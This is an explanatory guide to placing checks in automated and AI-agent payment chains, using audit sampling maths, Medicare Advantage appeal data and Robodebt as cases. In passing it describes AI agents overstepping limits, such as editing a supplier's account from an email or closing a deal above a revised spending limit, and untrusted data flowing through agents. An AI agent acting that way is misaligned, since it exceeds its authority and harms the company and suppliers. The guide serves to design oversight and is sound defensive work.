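Some wrong actions go ahead because a check missed them or the fault arose after the last check. A company can still find them by auditing finished cases or hearing complaints from the people affected. A check after the action is useful only if the company can still undo some of the harm or someone uses the result to fix the stage that caused it.

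Comparing a single payment with its original invoice would expose a fault that affects every payment, such as the extra 1% added by the reading software. If a fault affects only a share s of payments, the chance that n randomly chosen payments include at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

When s is 5%, the chance is 64% with 20 payments and 95% with 59. If the company audits once a month, the 1% fault can cost $48,000 before anyone looks. With weekly audits, it could still cost up to about $11,000.

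A refund may also not undo all of the harm. Schneider, of the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia, writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that some people felt pressure to borrow money or draw on their retirement savings early to pay their supposed debts. Most members of the later class action received only nominal payments.

### What appeals reveal about the other denials

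Appeals are an easy way to find errors, because the people affected look for them. But few people appeal, and those who do differ from those who don't. They may have a stronger case, a helpful doctor or more energy.

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, its insurance for older and some disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance permission for some kinds of care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

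The insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody appealed about 3.6 million of them, so the appeals don't show that four in five denials were wrong. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3% (if all the unappealed denials were right) to 97.8% (if they were all wrong). Even the lower figure is uncertain. KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, so the insurer may have decided those correctly on the information it had.

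KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which in 2025 denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 80.7% doesn't show that denials became more accurate, because the newer figure covers fewer insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of denials people appealed.

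The share of denials overturned on appeal depends on the appeal process as well as on the original decisions. In two other insurance markets that KFF examined, insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed denials. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may make insurers review appeals more carefully. A low share can mean that the original decisions were good or that insurers reviewed the appeals superficially.

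The share of appealed denials that insurers overturn also varies by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. The figure was 97% for denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, though this doesn't show what part the software played. For inpatient rehabilitation, insurers overturned only 43% of appealed denials, according to ASHE, an association for hospital engineers.

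Learning about the denials that nobody appealed requires examining a random sample of all denials. Fierce Healthcare's *OIG dings Medicare Advantage plans for use of prior authorization* reports that the inspector general reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Of the denied requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals.

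All three figures can be true at once. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong. Of those 130 patients, 61 appeal and win, while 14 of the other 870 appeal and lose. That makes 75 appeals, or 7.5% of denials, with a success rate of 81%. The other 69 wrongly denied patients never appeal, so they don't appear in the appeal statistics. The real split may differ, and because the 13% comes from only 250 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 17%.

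The reviewers could also identify causes because they read the case files. HHS OIG (2022) found that insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, and had asked for more documents when the file already held enough. An insurer can correct both practices for everyone, but it can't tell what to change from a success rate on appeal.

### Rulings that never reached the debt system

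Appeals can correct individual decisions without changing the system that made them. Australia's Robodebt scheme often calculated debts by averaging people's income, and people who received a demand could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114.

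In March 2017, Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, made one of the 431 decisions. Carney required the department to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department didn't attend, left two of the questions unanswered and didn't address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It kept using averaging on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected it.

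The department could do this because the first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would probably have made the rulings public. A May 2018 recommendation against one such appeal included a warning that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) calls this practice "administrative non-acquiescence", in which an agency accepts a ruling in the individual case but leaves the policy unchanged.

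The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) quotes Carney's estimate that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of 794,000 unlawful debts. Many people paid because they feared they had done something wrong and assumed the agency knew what it was doing. The small number of appeals was therefore not a sign that the agency's decisions were accurate.

The tribunal was an independent check with authority over each case, but nothing linked its rulings to the stage that raised the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that neither department involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officers.

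A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, its president must inform ministers of recurring problems, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou, the judge who led the old tribunal, believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers, but concedes that the department could have avoided a decision by offering to settle.

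Publishing a ruling doesn't force an agency to follow it either. According to the Ombudsman, the Department of Social Services announced in October 2024 that it would review a different group of debts using its own interpretation of the law, even though a tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on its method. An agency that thinks a tribunal is wrong should ask a court to settle the question, because otherwise the law is applied differently to people who appeal than to everyone else.

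A payables team makes the same mistake on a small scale if a clerk corrects each underpayment that a supplier complains about and then closes the case, because the fault stays in the chain. The clerk should also record the cause. After, say, three complaints with the same cause, the owner of the faulty stage should have to search for other suppliers who were underpaid for that reason.

### What 300 cases without an error prove

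A random sample can put an upper limit on the error rate even if it contains no errors. If the true rate is q, the chance of drawing n cases without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit, which at 95% confidence is

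1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a random sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.99%, and 3/n is a good approximation for a sample of n cases. With 30 cases and no errors, the limit is 9.5%, so a short run of good results proves little. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The total number of cases hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample, so an insurer with four million denials learns about as much from 300 cases as one with 40,000.

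Drug safety specialists use the 3/n rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Appeals have the same weakness as voluntary reports, because both depend on who decides to come forward.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only 75% of them cannot set the limit below about 1.3%. If the auditor compares the payment with the approval record instead of the original invoice, the auditor will never detect some kinds of error, however large the sample.

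Random sampling is also unlikely to catch the one invoice in 100,000 that loses $5 million, since a sample of 300 has only about a 0.3% chance of including it.

### Why the sample must include approved and unflagged cases

Auditors often start with cases that have already been flagged, because those are the most likely to contain errors. In the earlier example, the check at J3 stops about 25 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices, of which 15 are wrong and 10 are correct. Reviewing all 25 would show how many of the alarms were false, but it wouldn't uncover the 5 wrong invoices among the 975 that passed the check. A random sample of 300 from those 975 has about an 84% chance of including at least one of those 5.

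In the US unemployment insurance system, trained investigators reconstruct samples of both weekly payments and denied claims using data they have verified, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. For each error, they record the cause, who was responsible and where in the process it was detected. States have to take part, and the aim, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025), is to find system-wide problems and prevent future errors. If investigators sampled only payments, a state could improve its measured accuracy by denying more valid claims.

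An auditor can still examine more of the risky cases, but has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose the company audits all 50 invoices with changed bank accounts and finds 5 wrong, then audits 100 of the other 950 and finds 2 wrong. Simply dividing 7 errors by 150 invoices gives 4.7%, which is too high because the sample contains so many risky invoices. Weighting each group by its share of all invoices gives

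0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%.

### Recalling a payment error from a credit limit

By the time an audit finds a wrong output, later stages may already have used it. Suppose that on 3 March the gate at J3 correctly passes an instruction to pay the packaging supplier $4,800, but a faulty update makes the payment tool send $48,000. At J4, the tool reports the $48,000 payment to the supplier's record.

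The company advances each supplier up to 20% of what it has paid them over the past year. The correct total for this supplier is $60,000, which gives a limit of $12,000. The record shows $103,200, so the limit rises to $20,640. On 10 March the company advances the supplier $18,000 on a new order. The early-payment tool that a colleague built without telling the payables team also reads the limit and makes the supplier an offer. An auditor finds the wrong payment on 20 March.

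The company first has to find every decision that used the wrong figure. This is possible only if each stage recorded which version of the supplier's record it read. Staff start with the payment, list everything that used it, then list everything that used those results, and continue until nothing new appears. A list of the programs connected to the record today would not show which decisions they made between 3 and 20 March. The company should also log every program that reads the record, or staff will miss the colleague's tool.

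AI agents make this search harder if they keep notes between tasks. An agent might have written "this supplier is good for $20,000" in its memory, and correcting the supplier's record would not change that note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and describes rollback as the rarest capability. It calls for each stored item to carry its source, its date and the steps that produced it, so that someone can trace and reverse the decisions that relied on it. An agent could also store a link to the supplier's current limit instead of copying the number.

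Next, the company freezes the incorrect limit before anyone works out the right one. The freeze should apply to new advances and the early-payment offer, but not to the supplier's ordinary invoices, which are still due. The equivalent for a disputed benefit debt is to stop collecting it while it is under review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended this unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

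Staff then correct the payment record and recalculate everything that depends on it. The record should show that $48,000 went out and that the supplier owes $43,200 back, because deleting the payment would hide the money the company needs to recover. Restoring a copy of the record from 2 March would also be wrong, since it would erase a correct $5,000 payment made on 15 March. With that payment included, the proper total is $65,000 and the limit is $13,000.

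The advance of 10 March exceeded the correct maximum of $12,000 by $6,000. Because that money has passed a commit point, the company needs a compensating action, such as deducting the excess from future invoices with the supplier's agreement. The company can withdraw the early-payment offer if the supplier has not accepted it. Decisions that would be the same under the correct limit can stand.

Finally, the company tells everyone who received or relied on the wrong figure. The supplier needs to know why its limit has fallen and how to dispute the new calculation. The colleague needs to correct any copies in the early-payment tool, and the company needs to send a correction to any outside firm that received the limit, because it can't edit that firm's records. The team that runs the payment tool has to repair the update and check every payment the tool has sent since the update was installed,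 because other suppliers' limits may be wrong for the same reason.

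## Placing checks in an agent tool chain, step by step

Companies often respond to an incident by adding a check where it happened. Knight Capital did this in 2011 and later lost $460 million through a different system. A payables team can avoid that mistake by working through the whole chain before it builds anything.

### Map the stages and everyone who uses their output

The team starts with the five stages and four junctions it knows about, then reads the access logs to find what else uses each output. In the invoice chain, a month of logs for the supplier's record would show the colleague's early-payment tool. The logs might also show that the approving agent can edit the record. The agent could then copy in an account number from an email, and the check at J3 would accept it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator,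 recommends following untrusted data through a system in this way, a practice security engineers call taint tracing.

The map should also include programs outside the company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, that a chain a company believes it controls can gain an outside agent when a supplier starts using one. The company's agent then exchanges messages with a program that the company can't inspect or stop.

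### Mark the commit points

For every tool call, the team asks what the company could undo without anyone else's help. This identifies J3 as a commit point, along with two more beyond J4: an advance based on the new credit limit, and an early-payment offer once the supplier accepts it.

Waghmare and Sufi require a documented reason before anyone rates a tool as easier to reverse, and warn that a refund or delete function doesn't show that the loss is limited. For instance, a bank's "recall payment" button may only send a request to the bank that received the money.

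### Write down what each stage assumes

Each stage relies on things it doesn't test. The matching software relies on the reading software having got the amount right. The approving agent treats a match as meaning that the company owes the money, and the payment tool treats the account as the supplier's. The credit limit depends on the payment tool having sent the approved sum.

The team writes down which earlier stage makes sure each assumption is true. For two of them it writes "none", because no stage checks who owns the account or what condition the boxes are in. The team should address these gaps before it works on stages that only make occasional mistakes.

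A handover in plain prose can hide such gaps. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent receives a travel request that leaves out the departure airport. The agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request comes as a form, the empty field stops the booking until someone fills it in. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including cases where agents didn't ask for missing information. For the packaging invoice, the form at J2 needs a field for the number of undamaged boxes.

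### Find the last junction where the evidence exists

If the software attaches the email and the purchase order to the invoice, they can still be available at J3. The old contract, which lists the supplier's phone number, will stay in the files for years. The damaged boxes may be gone before the invoice arrives, so at J2 the chain should compare the bill with the warehouse's count on delivery. The bank statement, which shows what left the account, exists only after J3.

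### Estimate errors, losses and detection

The value formula uses an error rate, a loss and a detection rate. The team will rarely know the error rate, but it can calculate the break-even error rate and ask whether the true rate is likely to be higher.

Take a rule at J2 that multiplies the undamaged boxes by the agreed price. It costs almost nothing to run, but suppose it wrongly stops 1% of correct invoices at $20 each, and catches 90% of overcharges that would each cost $2,400. The break-even rate is

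0.01 × 20 / (0.9 × 2,400 + 0.01 × 20) ≈ 0.009%,

or one overcharged invoice in about 10,800. At 1,000 invoices a month, the rule pays for itself if the company would otherwise pay for one crushed delivery every 11 months. If recording the damage adds $1 of warehouse work per delivery, the threshold rises to one in 1,800. The team can probably answer that question by asking the warehouse manager.

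### Choose the form, the owner and the limits

A fixed rule should handle whatever the team can write down exactly. A model can read free text. A person is needed where the evidence lies outside the system, as with the phone call, or where the decision requires authority. IMDA also prefers fixed rules enforced by the system, partly because users write different instructions into their prompts.

The owner of a check should not benefit when errors get through. At J3 this rules out a payables manager who is judged by the number of invoices cleared, so the company assigns the gate to its financial controller. The controller is also responsible for the whole result, which is that the right supplier receives the right sum.

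The team then adds the caps from the earlier example: $100,000 an hour for all payments, and six payments a day and 20 a week to changed accounts. Some chains need a new cap for each run. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the data-privacy company Terminal 3 whose monthly transfer is capped at base salaries plus a margin. Someone declares the cap before each run, and hardware blocks any action that exceeds the agent's authority.

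Human reviewers also need a volume limit. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents, or adding reviewers, when the queue exceeds it. Fifty ten-minute calls a month take a clerk about eight hours. If a bank merger produces 150 changed accounts, some payments should wait so that the clerk doesn't have to rush the calls.

### Decide what happens on failure, timeout or silence

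A check sometimes returns no result because the software has crashed, the clerk is ill or the supplier doesn't pick up the phone. If nobody decides in advance what happens next, whoever programs the connection will decide, perhaps without noticing. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

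That works well for payments, but "deny" has to apply to the harmful action. When a parent didn't answer HMRC's letter, the harmful action was ending the child benefit, so the safe default was to keep paying while staff looked for other evidence.

A held payment also needs a deadline, because the supplier is waiting for money. After two working days the case goes to the controller, but no timer releases the payment.

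### The completed invoice chain

| Junction | Check | Evidence used | Owner | Who can override it | Default when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, reading to matching | Format, range and check-digit tests; a clerk rereads uncertain amounts | The original email and PDF | Payables systems manager | A payables clerk who has opened the original | The invoice goes to a clerk |
| J2, matching to approval | Undamaged boxes times agreed price must equal the total; no invoice may pass twice | Purchase order, warehouse count, list of matched invoices | Head of purchasing | The head of purchasing, but not the buyer who placed the order | The invoice waits, and the buyer gets a notice |
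| J3, approval to payment | A hard gate compares supplier, account and sum; a clerk phones about changed accounts; caps limit the volume | Approved sum, account on file, phone number from the old contract | Financial controller | The controller and another finance manager together, for one named payment | The payment waits; after two days the controller decides |
| J4, payment to supplier record | A program compares each reported payment with the bank's record; an auditor samples finished cases each month | Bank statement, approved sums, original invoices | Internal auditor | The chief accountant, in writing | The old credit limit stays, and no new advance goes out |

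The J3 gate works only if no agent can edit the account on file, so the company removes that permission and lets a clerk change the field after the phone call. At J4, the evidence comes from the bank because the payment tool may misreport what it did. On 3 March, a faulty update sent $48,000 instead of $4,800. A comparison the next morning would have exposed the error six days before the company paid the excessive advance.

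### Plant errors and move the checks

The table is a guess until the team has tried to get errors past the checks in it. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed-off test environment with few agents and a limited range of actions. They suggest introducing faults such as corrupted outputs, late replies, malformed messages, contradictory tool results and agents that don't respond. The team should also test the failures it has planned for. It could, for example, disconnect the phone-check queue for a day and see whether any payment to a changed account goes out.

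The team should also switch off one check at a time. Suppose it plants 40 misread amounts. With every check running, J1 stops 32, J2 stops six of the other eight, and two get through. With the clerk's rereading at J1 switched off, J2 stops 37 and three get through. A difference of one could easily be chance, so the rereading prevents few wrong payments, though it catches mistakes while they are cheaper to fix. If that saving is less than the clerk's wages, the clerk should spend the time on phone calls at J3.

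A team can't take these results from somebody else's chain, because chains differ in how often later stages correct earlier errors. Ro and colleagues found that later stages often repaired errors made in the middle. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, and a flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure.

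The company should repeat the tests when it changes a stage. IMDA advises defining in advance which changes trigger a review, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it.

### If payments became reversible for 24 hours

Suppose the company's bank now lets it cancel any transfer within 24 hours, without a fee or the recipient's consent, and the recipient can't use the money during that time. The commit point then moves from J3 to the end of the 24 hours.

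| Check | Payments final at J3 | Payments reversible for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the bank's record | Happens after the loss and protects only the credit limit | Happens before the new commit point and can cancel a wrong payment |
| Phone call about a changed account | Must come before the payment | Can come up to 24 hours after it |
| Update of the credit limit | Follows the comparison | Waits until the 24 hours are over |
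| Automatic comparison of supplier, account and sum | Comes before the payment | Stays, because it is quick and nearly free |
| Tests at J1 and J2 | Run early | Stay, because the evidence about the boxes still disappears |

The bank comparison improves the most, because the company could now use it to cancel the $48,000 payment. Before, the company had to ask the supplier to return $43,200.

Moving the phone call is less attractive. Of the 50 changed accounts a month, 45 are genuine. If the clerk can't reach a fifth of those suppliers within a day, nine suppliers a month will see a payment arrive and then disappear, so the company may reasonably prefer to keep calling first.

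If the company does move the call, it also has to change the default, because doing nothing now makes the payment final instead of keeping the money in the company's account. A program should cancel each payment shortly before the deadline unless the clerk has confirmed the account. A transfer sent on Friday at 4 p.m. becomes final on Saturday afternoon, so the company also needs someone on duty then or an earlier cut-off on Fridays.

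All of this depends on the bank's exact terms. If the recipient's bank has to agree to the reversal, or if a criminal can withdraw the money within the hour, J3 is still the commit point and every check stays where it was.

### Eight principles for placing checks

1. Check a claim while someone can still compare it with its source. The support is experimental, though limited to wrong numbers: Singh and Pawar's planted errors were harder to detect once they were part of a narrative.
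2. Put a hard gate directly before each commit point. This rests on case history: at Citigroup, only the blocks that the trader could not dismiss stopped any orders.
3. Give a checker new evidence before paying for a better checker. In an experiment with coding agents, an AI approver raised far fewer false alarms once it could see what a command had done in a trial run.
4. Treat a mismatch or an unanswered letter as a reason to ask. The support is case history: Robodebt's officials and HMRC both acted on mismatches without investigating them first.
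5. Let fixed rules decide whatever the team can state exactly, and save people for the rest. In experiments, ordinary policy software made no errors on formal access requests, while people missed most of the dangerous commands planted in a stream of prompts.
6. Limit the volume of actions even if each one passes its own test. Here the argument is mostly reasoning, since a cap limits the loss whatever the cause. Studies of stock-market halts disagree about their side effects.
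7. Make one person or stage answerable for the final result. In an experiment with Claude models, teams of AI agents built safer programs when they had a safety lead.
8. Keep a check only if it catches errors that the others miss. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, two further checks of the same kind added almost nothing to the first. The rule for weighing such a gain against its cost comes from reasoning.

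### Where official guidance puts the checks

The main official and professional guidance appeared between December 2025 and August 2026. Its many shared recommendations include narrow permissions for agents, containment of failures and extra care with irreversible actions.

IMDA gives the most direct advice on placement. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", which include high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, with an audit every two weeks. An engineer approves each action for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

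This method sorts actions by risk, so it would put a person at J3 but would probably miss J2 and J4, because matching an invoice is harmless in itself and staff can easily edit a credit limit. It doesn't account for where the evidence disappears or who will use the output next. Applied literally, it would also require someone to approve 1,000 payments a month. Under the invoice table, a clerk reviews only the 50 with changed accounts, because people who approve everything tend to stop reading. IMDA recognises that danger and mentions requiring approval only above a set amount as one option.

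Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each kind of failure. They recommend structured forms for handovers, and their options include automatic tests of the data passed at each handover and a final comparison with the user's original request. They deliberately don't say which controls to choose, because the right ones depend on the stakes and the cost. That is fair for a report covering every industry, but a company with a budget for three checks still has to decide where to put them.

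OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, drew on more than 100 specialists to list the ten main risks of AI agents. One is cascading failure, in which a fault spreads from agent to agent. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells such controls, calls for isolation between agents, short-lived credentials, tamper-evident logs, and circuit breakers between the planner that chooses an action and the executor that carries it out. The summary places the circuit breakers at a specific junction, which corresponds to J3 in the invoice chain.

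Six cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand wrote a joint guide to securing agentic AI, which CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced on 1 May. According to Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, which quotes the guide, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should begin with lower-risk tasks. This advice fits the procedure but doesn't specify which junction to check.

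*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) suggests considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value repetitive process before giving it to an agent. If the packaging order is identical every month, a fixed monthly payment to a confirmed account would remove the need to read an emailed invoice.

### When the stages belong to different companies

The reading software may come from one vendor and the payment tool from another, while the supplier runs its own agent. Under IMDA's framework, the organisation that deploys agents remains accountable for their actions and should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It should also ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls, and narrow what the agent may do if a vendor won't provide them. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents built into a vendor's software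 to that vendor's system.

Suppose the reading vendor's update causes the company to pay the wrong account. A contract may let the company recover its loss from the vendor, but the company still owes the supplier $4,800. The company should therefore run the J3 gate itself, much as US brokers must keep direct control of the tests on orders sent under their name.

Reid and colleagues explain that a company's ability to impose checks on others depends on what binds them. If a single company owns the whole chain, its management can add any check it likes. Companies that share a marketplace or a contract can have joint checks only if the shared rules provide for them. Strangers on the open internet may have no common rules, so the safest course is to assume that any unknown agent could be hostile.

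Their purchase example shows how a check can fail at such a boundary. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's system. The agent read the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller now has a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Rereading the limit immediately before closing the deal would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have left time to withdraw. In the invoice chain, the J3 gate should likewise read the approved sum and the caps at the moment of payment.

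After an error, the companies have to reconstruct what happened from separate logs. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities for agents and a log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops a company from later presenting a different version of the record, though it doesn't prove the record is true.

The contract should also define the terms passed at each junction, because two systems can use the same field name for different things. For example, a payment provider might report "completed" when the bank has accepted the instruction, while the buyer's software treats "completed" as confirmation that the supplier has the money. Both logs would then be correct even though the supplier is still unpaid.
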